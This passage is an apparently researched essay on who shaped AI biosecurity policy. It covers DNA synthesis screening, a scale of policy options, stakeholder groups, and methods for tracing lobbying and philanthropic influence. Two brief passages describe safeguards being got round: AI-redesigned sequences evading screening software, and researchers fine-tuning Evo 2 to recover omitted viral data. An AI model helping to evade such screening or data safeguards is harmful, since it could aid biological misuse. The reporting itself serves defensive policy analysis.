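# Whose Expertise Shaped AI Biosecurity Policy: Companies, Protein Designers, Biosecurity Specialists and Funders

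## AI biosecurity policy and the groups that try to shape it

AI biosecurity policy is the body of laws, orders, guidance and standards meant to keep artificial intelligence from helping anyone cause biological harm. Most of it dates from 2023 or later, but its main instrument, the screening of DNA orders, is older. Since 2009, a group of companies that make DNA to order has followed a common procedure for checking orders and customers' identities. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American practice as a series of reactive steps by government and private bodies. AI gave governments a new reason to take such steps and brought new people into the debate, who disagree about whose views the resulting policies reflect.

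### Two kinds of AI, and the step from file to molecule

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, by the Oxford biosecurity researcher Sandbrink (2023), introduced the usual division of the AI systems at issue into general-purpose chatbots and biological AI models. Chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude learn from large amounts of text. The worry is that they may teach people to misuse biology, because they can gather scattered knowledge, explain it to beginners and help when an experiment fails. Biological AI models learn mainly from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and may design new ones. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, RFdiffusion generates new protein structures, and Evo 2, trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, can write long stretches of genome. Sandbrink expected chatbots mostly to lower the barrier to misuse, so that more people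 could do what a few can do already, and design models to raise the ceiling of harm, so that a skilled group could do worse things than anyone can now. He called these risks largely speculative. Official texts still use his term for the design models, "biological design tools".

The evidence on teaching is mixed. Researchers measure it with uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews several. In one randomised trial with 153 participants, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly help novices complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of work done entirely on a computer, novices with a language model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and from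 each other and that written instructions do not convey, probably explains part of the gap. Researchers disagree about how much protection the need for tacit knowledge gives, and the laboratory trial tested models that are now more than a year old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the overall effect on risk as substantially uncertain.

AI agents, which are general-purpose models that can plan and use software, now operate biological AI models for users. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) argues that this combination could create greater risks than either technology poses alone. The Forum is the joint body of the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, so it has a stake in who is asked to reduce those risks. It assigns testing and monitoring to its own members, and also points to safeguards outside the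 models, such as synthesis screening.

For anyone writing rules, the difference in number between frontier models and biological design tools matters as much as the difference in function. A handful of companies make frontier models. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, though this includes tools that don't design anything. Most biological AI tools are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and alter them. Only 3% of 375 surveyed tools had any safeguards, according to a digest of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by BISI, a British think tank.

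Neither kind of model makes anything physical. A design is a string of letters in a file until someone turns it into DNA or RNA, usually by ordering it from a supplier and sometimes by printing it on a benchtop synthesiser in their own lab. Synthesis screening happens at this point. Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the supplier compares the order with sequences associated with pathogens, toxins and other hazards. If it finds a sequence of concern, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. The comparison is the weak spot, because AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but still does the same thing. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which researchers showed this and disclosed it privately, after which revised screening software did much better.

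### A scale of policy options

Governments can intervene at several points along that path. The options run roughly from advice to control over the model itself:

1. Voluntary guidance recommends screening and leaves the choice to suppliers. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) took this course, first in a draft, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), and later in HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023).
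2. A funding condition binds only those who take government research money, for example by making them buy DNA from suppliers that screen. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) worked this way. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that this lever would capture most biological research and miss a lone attacker who takes no federal money.
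3. A binding duty on DNA suppliers applies whoever the customer is. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would have the Secretary of Commerce impose one, as Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* sets out.
4. A duty on model developers makes them test their models or report on them, without necessarily stopping a release. Some developers want a version of this. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that frontier developers test for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).
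5. Restriction of models or training data limits what developers may build or release, through licences, controlled access or the removal of pathogen data. The makers of Evo 2 left out viruses that infect humans by their own choice. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later got around the omission, with modest results, by training the model further.

The term "model restriction" covers both options that bind developers. The scale is a simplification because it combines how strongly a rule affects behaviour with whom the rule applies to. A funding condition that can cost a university its grants may change more behaviour than a weakly enforced law. A government can also move a long way toward compulsion without regulating AI developers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* counts this as an advantage of synthesis screening, since the burden falls mainly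 on DNA suppliers.

### The main texts

*2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the preparedness office of HHS, and *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, fill in the rows on 2024 and 2025. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), is a useful account of the newest US policy, though NTI is campaigning for a law that would go further.

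| Date | Text | Place on the scale | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | HHS screening guidance | Voluntary guidance | Recommends that DNA suppliers screen orders and customers; HHS had published the draft in November 2009 |
| 13 October 2023 | Revised HHS guidance | Voluntary guidance | HHS widens its advice from suppliers to everyone involved in synthetic DNA and RNA |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 (US) | Funding condition; duty on model developers | Orders a screening framework and reporting on large models; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
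| 29 April 2024 | Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (US) | Funding condition | Ties federal life sciences money to suppliers that screen, as ASPR summarises it |
| August 2024 | AI Act enters into force (EU) | Duty on model developers | Makes developers of the most capable general models assess and reduce systemic risks; enforcement powers date from August 2026, by BISI's account |
| 8 October 2024 | Screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids (UK) | Voluntary guidance | Advises users and suppliers; listed by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security |
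| 5 May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 (US) | Funding condition | Tells agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework, as ASPR notes |
| July 2025 | America's AI Action Plan (US) | Plan without legal force | Recommends screening as a funding condition and government testing of frontier models |
| July 2025 | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (EU) | Voluntary route to meeting a duty on model developers | Names biological weapons among the risks that signatories must assess |
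| December 2025 | Proposed Biotech Act (EU) | Binding duty on DNA suppliers, if adopted | Would write biosecurity checks on synthetic DNA into EU law |
| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research (US) | Funding condition | Leaves purely computational work alone unless an entity of concern takes part, according to the Congressional Research Service |
| 5 November 2026 | NSTM-6, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (US) | Funding condition | Limits federally funded buyers to certified suppliers, in full force from October 2027, as NTI explains |

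US federal policy has hardly gone beyond the funding condition, except for the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, which lasted less than fifteen months. The Congressional Research Service notes that NSTM-6 places duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI models. The EU, by contrast, imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models before it had any screening law.

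### Who wants a say

Three of the groups build models. Frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hold test results on their own systems that outsiders often cannot reproduce. Developers of biological AI models include EvolutionaryScale, the company behind the protein model ESM3, and the Arc Institute, the non-profit behind Evo 2. Academic protein design labs overlap with these developers but depend on open publication. The best known is David Baker's Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington, the source of RFdiffusion. In 2024, researchers in this field wrote their own voluntary commitments, called Responsible AI x Biodesign.

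Pathogen biosecurity specialists, including Tom Inglesby and Gigi Gronvall of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Kevin Esvelt of MIT, were working on these problems long before chatbots. They don't always agree with one another. When the White House issued its high-risk research policy in July 2026, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, thought it could turn out too permissive or too restrictive. Gronvall told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that she thought it was intended to chill infectious disease research in general.

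Gene synthesis companies such as Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies make DNA, and many belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group founded in 2009. Gammack, who runs Ansa, asks Congress to regulate his own industry, partly for commercial reasons, since screening costs money and a competitor that skips it may win the order. Hopkins, who works at the Johns Hopkins center, supports enforceable screening in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), but lists regulatory capture among the risks, meaning that the regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own.

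Organisations funded by philanthropy pay for research, carry it out, or do both. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the funder named most often. NTI depends on donations and grants. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Its staff members Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) restated this target in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* the day after NSTM-6 came out.

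The last two groups, scholars of past weapons programmes and scientists outside the US and Europe, appear in this debate mostly through complaints, their own or made on their behalf, that they were not consulted. The scholars study why states and terrorist groups that tried to make biological weapons so often struggled. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) attributes much of the difficulty to expertise and organisation. Scientists outside the US and Europe are subject to rules that others write, while outsiders worry about gaps in screening where they work. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis suppliers, according to ChinaTalk, and *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found that many suppliers in low- and middle-income countries have no explicit mandate to screen. These scientists also have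 institutions of their own that work on biosecurity. IndiaBioscience reported on a screening workshop that the Indian Institute of Science co-hosted in Bengaluru in February 2026, and a researcher from the Asia Centre for Health Security in Singapore co-wrote *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026).

### Why the count depends on the counter

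Some people fit more than one of these categories. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, a frontier AI company, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker for work on proteins, so he could be classed as a company executive or as a developer of biological AI models. Sandbrink, who gave the field its standard distinction, is a biosecurity specialist by training, but Open Philanthropy paid for his doctoral research, so the field's use of his vocabulary could count as evidence of specialist or philanthropic influence.

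In June 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) published an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), in which 68 signatories called on Congress to make screening compulsory. Eleven of them hold posts at five AI companies or at OpenAI's foundation, and the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are listed first. Eight work for three gene synthesis companies, and Baker is the only one who runs an academic protein design lab. Although AI executives head the list, the main organisers were two think tanks, FAI and the Institute for Progress, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), and the letter's request is close to what biosecurity specialists had been recommending for nearly two decades. No signatory gives an affiliation outside the US and Europe, which is unsurprising in a letter to Congress. The only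 apparent scholar of past weapons programmes is Richard Danzig, who signed as a former Secretary of the Navy but was also lead author of a 2012 study of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and its attempts to make biological and chemical weapons. The letter is evidence that these groups agreed, but not of who persuaded whom.

### The rival answers and the four tests

Four answers to the question of whose expertise shaped AI biosecurity policy have serious support. The first credits philanthropically funded think tanks with putting AI and biology on the agenda and drafting policy proposals. The second is that frontier AI companies set the terms of policy, because governments relied on them to say what their models could do. The third, which is less common, is that protein design labs and developers of biological AI models had a decisive say, mainly in keeping restrictions off their own work. The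 fourth is that pathogen biosecurity specialists and the gene synthesis industry had settled the main policy before AI came along, and that later groups attached themselves to it. Some also complain that scholars of past weapons programmes and scientists outside the US and Europe had too little say, which could be true whichever answer is right.

Executive Order 14110 offers the first test of whose expertise shaped policy. It combined synthesis screening with duties on model developers, and drafts, meetings and earlier proposals may show where each came from. The change of US administration in 2025 is closer to a natural experiment, since provisions that depended on allies in office should have disappeared when those allies left. The UK and the EU allow a comparison because some of the same companies and funders were active there and the texts came out differently. The hardest test is the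 American preference for synthesis screening over restrictions on biological AI models. Unequal influence might explain it, but so might the simpler fact that screening already existed, placed almost no burden on AI developers and had few declared opponents.

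## How influence on a policy text can be traced

An organisation can meet the officials who write a policy and get the policy it wanted without having influenced it. The meetings give it access, a chance to put its case to the people who decide. Getting the policy it wanted means that the outcome agrees with its preferences. It had influence only if the text would have been different had it kept quiet. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, defines influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with its preferences. Critics and admirers of a lobby both tend to infer influence from access or agreement alone, which is easy to do with the open letter of June 2026 on mandatory screening.

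Lobbying officials is only one way to have influence. Dür also counts campaigns to change public opinion, efforts to get sympathetic people elected or appointed, and the structural power of businesses whose investment decisions matter so much that officials consider their wishes without being asked. Influence is harder to judge when a group has opponents, because a group that seems to have failed may have prevented something worse. A group that shaped the first proposal has no need to lobby later, so a researcher who looks only at the last few months before a decision would miss its influence.

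### Process tracing

In process tracing, a researcher treats influence as a chain of events and looks for evidence of every link. The researcher starts with a claim, for example that a think tank got a clause into an executive order, and lists the rival explanations. If the claim is true, the think tank wanted the clause and told someone with influence over the draft, who got it included. Each step should have left traces, such as a memo, a calendar entry or a changed draft. The researcher then asks whether a rival explanation would have left any traces found.

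Political scientists sort the evidence by how much it can prove, using names that Stephen Van Evera introduced in the 1990s. A hoop test looks for something that must exist if the claim is true. For example, the think tank's proposal must be older than the clause, and somebody involved in the drafting must have had a way of hearing about it. Failing this test rules the claim out, but passing it proves little, because several other groups will usually pass too. A smoking-gun test looks for something that would be very unlikely unless the claim were true, such as an email in which an official pastes the think tank's paragraph into the draft. Such an email would nearly prove the claim, but failing to find one means little, since officials may never have put the exchange in writing or may not have released the record.

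Much published work relies on the weaker kind of evidence. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's 1995 study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of company heads, and its role in the treaty that relaunched European integration in the 1980s. Her case rested on the group's access to leaders, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing. One would expect all three if the group had influence, but one might also see them if leaders already wanted the treaty and found the industrialists' support useful.

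The method's great advantage is that a researcher who knows one case well can weigh several explanations against each other. Its main weakness is missing evidence. When lobbying takes place behind closed doors, the researcher may mistake a lack of proof for proof that nothing happened. Interviews fill some of the gaps, but lobbyists like to claim impact and officials like to claim independence. There is also no agreed standard for how much influence counts as a lot. Dür describes a forum of oil companies that helped to stop a European compensation fund for oil pollution, which it had strongly opposed. The author of the case study still judged the forum not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür disagrees, and I think rightly so

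The forum got what it wanted. The same problem arises with screening rules, where technical details, such as which sequences count, can determine how much a rule costs and how much it catches.

Lobbying activity is also an unreliable measure of influence. European farm groups may barely lobby on a proposal because officials have already softened it to avoid angering them. Other groups lobby hard mainly to impress their members.

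### Preference attainment

Preference attainment skips the chain of events and measures how close the outcome is to what each actor wanted. The researcher puts the possible policies on a scale, then marks the status quo, the outcome and each actor's ideal. One common score is the distance that the decision moved policy toward the actor:

Gain = |ideal − status quo| − |ideal − outcome|

Suppose regulation is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, and the status quo is 0. Actor A wants 6, actor B wants 10, and the government settles on 5.

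- A's gain is |6 − 0| − |6 − 5| = 6 − 1 = 5.
- B's gain is |10 − 0| − |10 − 5| = 10 − 5 = 5.

The two score the same, though A got nearly everything it wanted and B only half. Anyone whose ideal was 5 or higher would score 5, so the formula does not distinguish moderates from radicals. If the researcher leaves out the status quo and measures only the distance between each ideal and the outcome, A looks far more successful than B. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) likewise found that assessments of success differ depending on whether they account for the reversion point, the policy that would apply if nobody decided anything.

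Neither score shows that A or B influenced the policy, because the government may have chosen 5 for its own reasons. A third hypothetical actor, C, who wanted no regulation at all, would score −5. If the government had planned to choose 8 and C persuaded it to choose 5 instead, C would have had the most influence despite having the worst score.

The method is useful for comparing many groups over many decisions, where luck should partly even out, and it works even if nobody observed the lobbying. It is harder to use on a single policy with several parts. An organisation may want strict synthesis screening but no model restrictions, so its position has to be measured on two scales. There is also no natural unit for the distance between a funding condition and a binding duty.

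### Comparing the words

Software can also help measure preference attainment by estimating groups' positions from their documents. *Interest group influence on EU policy-making* (Klüver, 2009), an early conference paper from a larger project, used Wordfish, a program that places documents on a scale according to how often they use particular words. Klüver compared interest groups' positions with the European Commission's proposals on 15 issues and planned to extend the work to 59. She hypothesized, among other things, that groups have more influence on complex issues because officials need their expertise. If so, groups with technical knowledge should have more influence on AI biosecurity policy than on simpler issues.

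Text-reuse matching detects copying by cutting two documents into short runs of words and finding the runs they share. The software discards stock phrases, such as the names of laws, and the researcher then checks which document came first. If a long, unusual passage appears in a think tank's memo and later in an order, that is good evidence that someone copied it. Short matches are much weaker evidence, because both texts may draw on a third, and organisations often borrow the government's own language when they write to it. The method misses ideas that officials have put in their own words.

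### Interviews and reputation surveys

Researchers can also trace influence by asking groups about their own influence or one another's, or by asking outside experts. Dür notes that this method is fairly simple and probably covers every channel of influence, including those that leave no documents. But it measures perceived influence. Groups may exaggerate their influence to please members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. On European trade policy, campaign groups complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the campaign groups. Experts may repeat what they have read, including the common belief that big companies are powerful. Asking about one clause should get better answers than asking about influence in general, which makes people average over very different decisions.

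*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the best-known interview study of industry influence on AI policy. It draws on 17 interviews, including one group interview, held in January and February 2024: two with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people in US civil society, three in EU civil society and one in the UK. No interviewee then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. Interviewees saw a table of possible channels of influence, could add to it, and said which ones mattered most at the time.

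| Channel | Interviews naming it, of 17 | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies' voluntary safety policies become the starting point for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund laboratories and research centres |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of their models and training data |
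| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials defer to engineers and admire chief executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored content and co-host media events |

Most interviewees worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed the more familiar accusation that companies use regulation to affect competition. Most interviewees also did not believe that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it had.

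The ranking is based on how many interviews mentioned each channel, so it does not measure how much any channel changed a policy. The sample was small and not random, and the study was not specifically about biosecurity. More important here, it covered only companies, so it cannot show whether they had more influence than philanthropically funded think tanks or whether those think tanks used the same channels. The researchers did the study at RAND, a policy research organisation that also works on AI biosecurity and so is itself part of the debate.

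Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) later made a stronger accusation in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, and they want policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency. They searched news coverage of large international AI events and found 249 instances of what they classify as mechanisms of capture. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and what counts as knowledge, and ways of getting around existing law. The finding about public debate fits the high ranking of agenda-setting in the interviews, but an attempt to shape a debate may fail. News articles also overrepresent influence that journalists can see, and a quiet conversation about one paragraph of a biosecurity order would probably not be reported.

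### Official records

Freedom-of-information requests offer the best chance of finding conclusive evidence of influence, because they can produce emails, calendars and drafts. In the US, the Freedom of Information Act covers agencies such as HHS, but not Congress or the president's closest advisers, and agencies may withhold much of their internal discussion before a decision. These gaps are a serious limit when the main policy texts are executive orders.

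Lobbying disclosures show who paid for lobbying and on what subject. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. The filings don't show what a lobbyist said or whether anyone listened. A company that hires lobbyists appears in them, but a foundation that pays for research and fellowships may hardly appear. Anyone who relied on disclosures alone would therefore tend to conclude that companies had the most influence.

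Records of staff secondments and outside funding for government posts can also help trace influence. One interviewee in the 2024 study said that some government roles have no public funding and depend on third parties. To use such a case, a researcher would need the dates of the post, its duties and the text that the person worked on. Even these details would establish only access and perhaps a shared outlook, because the person may have disagreed with the funder or had no say over the clause in question.

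Published comments are plentiful and easier to get. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI, and used freedom-of-information requests to seek comments that agencies had not posted. They left out very short comments and near-identical ones from mass campaigns. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources as comments from businesses. This counts against the idea that companies get their way by overwhelming regulators with technical evidence, at least in published comments. It doesn't show that companies had less influence, because they can also use lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

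An official reply to a comment does not prove that the comment influenced the policy. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments were not accompanied by any change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, and the study's author argues that they did this partly to defend their rules in court.

Comments are most useful for tracing influence when the government publishes a draft, a final version and its reasons for the changes, as HHS did with its first screening guidance. The 2009 draft advised suppliers to screen only double-stranded DNA above a certain length. At a meeting in January 2010, scientists and policy specialists suggested dropping the minimum length, and the organisers submitted a summary as a formal comment. According to Epstein and colleagues, HHS agreed that the minimum was arbitrary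 and removed it as a condition for screening, but refused requests to widen the definition of a sequence of concern. Because several commenters had criticised the minimum, the evidence supports crediting the consultation more than any one commenter.

### A real case: the funding condition

The US funding condition for synthesis screening is a good test of these methods because it appears in so many texts. The table gives Epstein and colleagues' account of its history.

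| Date | Text | What happened to the idea |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | Report of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an official advisory panel | The board recommends tying federal funding to the use of compliant suppliers |
| October 2010 | HHS screening guidance | HHS keeps screening voluntary, even for people with federal research money |
| October 2015 | Report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research institute | Sarah Carter and Robert Friedman argue that a condition would give suppliers a strong incentive, because federal grantees and contractors are such a large share of customers |
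| February 2021 | Maryland House Bill 1256 | Would apply a similar condition to state money, but fails within two months |
| August 2022 | California Assembly Bill 1963 | Tells the California State University to write purchasing guidance that favours suppliers with safeguards |
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | President Biden adopts the condition for federal research money |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | President Trump orders a revised version |
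| July 2025 | America's AI Action Plan | The administration recommends the condition again, with enforcement |

*Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, published after the plan came out, calls the condition "one of our main recommendations", where "our" refers to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A program that compared the plan with the advice the government received in 2025 would find a good match and might credit the Center. But the idea was nearly two decades old, and the guide itself points out that the plan mirrors the May order, which renewed a provision of Executive Order 14110. A program that searched all the earlier texts would find the idea in those of an advisory board, a research institute, state legislators and two presidents, but could not tell which of them mattered. It might also miss the board's 2006 text if the wording had changed since.

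Tracing influence means asking who originated the idea, who persuaded the government to adopt it in 2023, and who, if anyone, helped it survive in 2025. The Center's advice on the Action Plan came too late to explain the idea's origin or its adoption, but the Center can't be ruled out altogether, because one of its specialists, Gigi Gronvall, had testified for the Maryland bill in 2021. The 2006 board was early enough to be the origin, at least among the texts listed here. Its advice alone cannot explain adoption, because an interagency group later preferred voluntary guidance, which was easier to update and needed no new regulatory system. Only evidence about the drafting of Executive Order 14110 can show what changed between then and 2023.

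Under preference attainment, whether the funding condition's survival counts as a gain for the Center depends on the starting point. President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and compared with having no funding condition, the Action Plan was a clear gain. But the May order had already called for a revised condition, so compared with that order, the plan was mostly a restatement. The plan's call for suppliers to share data so that they can spot malicious customers would make a better test because it is newer. Hopkins says the 2024 framework did not fully address such sharing. Fewer people are likely to have asked for it, so it should be easier to find out who did.

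The people who wrote these texts also overlap. Gerald Epstein, lead author on the history used here, co-wrote a 2007 report on policy options for synthetic genomics with Friedman, who then co-wrote the 2015 report. Epstein's inside knowledge makes his account valuable, but he is also describing his own work and that of his colleagues. This overlap makes it hard to treat each report as a separate source of influence.

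### Three theories and the traces they should leave

Peter Haas argued in 1992 that officials who don't understand a problem turn to an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share a policy aim and beliefs about the problem's causes. If such a community shaped AI biosecurity policy, its members should have agreed on the main measures before officials adopted them, and officials should have asked for their advice or given them posts. Governments that listened to the same experts should also have made similar choices, even where their industries differed.

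Haas's theory applies only to experts who share beliefs about causes, and those working on synthesis screening may not agree enough to qualify. Epstein and colleagues describe three schools of thought. One sees screening requirements as largely for show, another values them mainly for protecting the gene synthesis industry from liability, and a third thinks they could prevent a catastrophe. The last two groups could sign the same letter while believing different things about the danger, so a joint request is not enough to show that they share beliefs about causes.

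Theories of regulatory capture start with the regulated industry. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard for proving capture and gave more attention to capture that weakens rules. Wei and colleagues draw on this later work and count a case as capture only if industry influence produced a policy outcome against the public interest. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

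Capture would leave different traces in the two industries. Large gene synthesis companies might push for requirements that smaller competitors could not afford. AI companies might support screening because it puts the cost on someone else, while privately opposing duties on their own models. In either case, the evidence would be drafts that changed after contact with the companies, and officials who relied on the companies' information without checking it. A company's public support for a rule is weak evidence of capture, because the rule may be good for everyone. The public interest is also hard to define, because the 17 interviews produced 14 different goals for AI regulation. Showing that capture explains the American preference for screening over model restrictions would require evidence for both parts of the definition.

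John Kingdon's multiple streams theory, from the 1980s, is mainly about timing. Problems, policy proposals and political conditions develop more or less separately, and a proposal has a chance of adoption when the three come together. People who have been promoting a solution for years then attach it to whatever problem has officials' attention. The evidence of this would be a proposal that went unadopted for years and was then adopted suddenly, after its promoters had changed their account of what it was for.

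The funding condition fits this well, since almost seventeen years passed between the board's recommendation and Executive Order 14110. Hopkins and her co-author Ishan Mehta apply Kingdon's theory to screening policy as a whole. They count three federal actions from 2006 to 2018, and 18 in the four years from 2022. In their account, the pandemic and AI drew attention to the problem, years of industry practice supplied a workable solution, and support from both parties and from industry made the politics easier.

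Kingdon's theory is almost too easy to fit to events. The Maryland bill failed in 2021, even though the pandemic had made biosecurity a public concern and the solution was already available. Unready politics can explain that failure only if there is evidence for them besides the failure itself. The local technology industry's opposition is some evidence, since it argued that the matter called for federal regulation. The theory also does not identify who promoted the solution. It would fit equally well if a foundation, an AI company or a biosecurity specialist had taken the opportunity in 2023.

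## The case that philanthropically funded think tanks led

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay by Sentinel Bio staff for the Institute for Progress, puts the number of people worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security at fewer than 50. In a field this small, a funder can have a great deal of influence without lobbying anyone. If it pays for the researchers who write policy papers, the fellowships that bring experts into government and the meetings where suppliers and officials work out common tools, an official seeking advice will mostly meet people it has funded.

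The best version of the case that philanthropy led is that policy would have come out differently had the money gone elsewhere, because different people with different worries would have given the advice. This could be true even if nobody took orders from a funder. The funder is usually Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

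### The grants

By March 2026, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had made more than 140 biosecurity grants worth over $260 million, according to a copy of its fund page on Longterm Wiki, a website that compiles data on funders. The table lists large grants to organisations that advise governments or supply them with evidence. Most of the figures come from Open Philanthropy's grant pages. The Johns Hopkins figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2026), and the figure for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's 2022 grant comes from the same site's entry on the commission. The total for CSET comes from Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

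| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | $97 million, 2019–2021 | Launch of the centre and later support |
| RAND, AI and emerging technology | $22 million in three gifts | Training, a research fund and a technology policy centre, among other work |
| RAND, biosecurity | $14 million | Research, and training for future specialists |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | $10 million, March 2023 | Biosecurity and global catastrophic risks |
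| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | $9.8 million in two grants, 2022 and 2025 | US biodefence policy |
| SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risk | $8 million in three grants | General support and early warning of new pathogens |
| Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank | $7 million in three grants | Biosecurity fellowships and policy work |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank | $5.1 million | General support |

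Open Philanthropy also supported NTI's biosecurity programme, as Longterm Wiki's *NTI Biosecurity Program Support 2023* records.

Politico reported in May 2023 that the biosecurity gift to RAND was $10 million. Open Philanthropy puts it at $14 million, as does Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, whose page still listed that figure in November 2025. The funder's own figure is the better one, and Open Philanthropy may have added to the gift after Politico's story. Open Philanthropy let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend both this gift and its money for AI and emerging technology. He therefore chose what the money would fund, at least formally, although the head of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme had recommended the biosecurity gift.

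The table makes the network look more focused on AI biosecurity policy than it was. More than half of the money went to CSET, which works on technology and security in general. The wider biosecurity programme also paid for antiviral drugs and a study of germ-killing ultraviolet light, which have little to do with the rules for AI or DNA suppliers. Some recipients also have other funders. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* reports that NTI won an OpenAI grant for a system to share information about biological threats from AI. SecureBio has a grant from the OpenAI Foundation, and says it made clear that the money would not influence what it says about any company's models.

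Grantees generally deny that money affects their conclusions. Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesman, told Politico that strict guidelines prevent funders from influencing RAND's analysis. CSET said it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), though mostly critical of the network, says that donors often support people who already agree with them.

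I find these replies plausible, but they only address whether funders controlled researchers' conclusions. A researcher who would have reached the same conclusion without a grant might not have had the job, or the time to brief Congress, without it. A funder could therefore have influenced policy without ever asking anyone to change a sentence. The Examiner also notes the view that such giving makes wealthy donors' preferences more prominent in policy discussions.

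Timing is a more serious problem for the philanthropic case. The funding condition dates back to 2006, years before any grant in the table, so these grants can't have produced the idea. They may have paid for the people who kept the idea under discussion, or who had a proposal ready when AI attracted officials' attention in 2023.

### Fellowships and secondments

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays technology specialists to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico found that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. By October 2023, more than a dozen fellows held posts. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy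 wrote on its website that fellows would help draft legislation and educate members of Congress.

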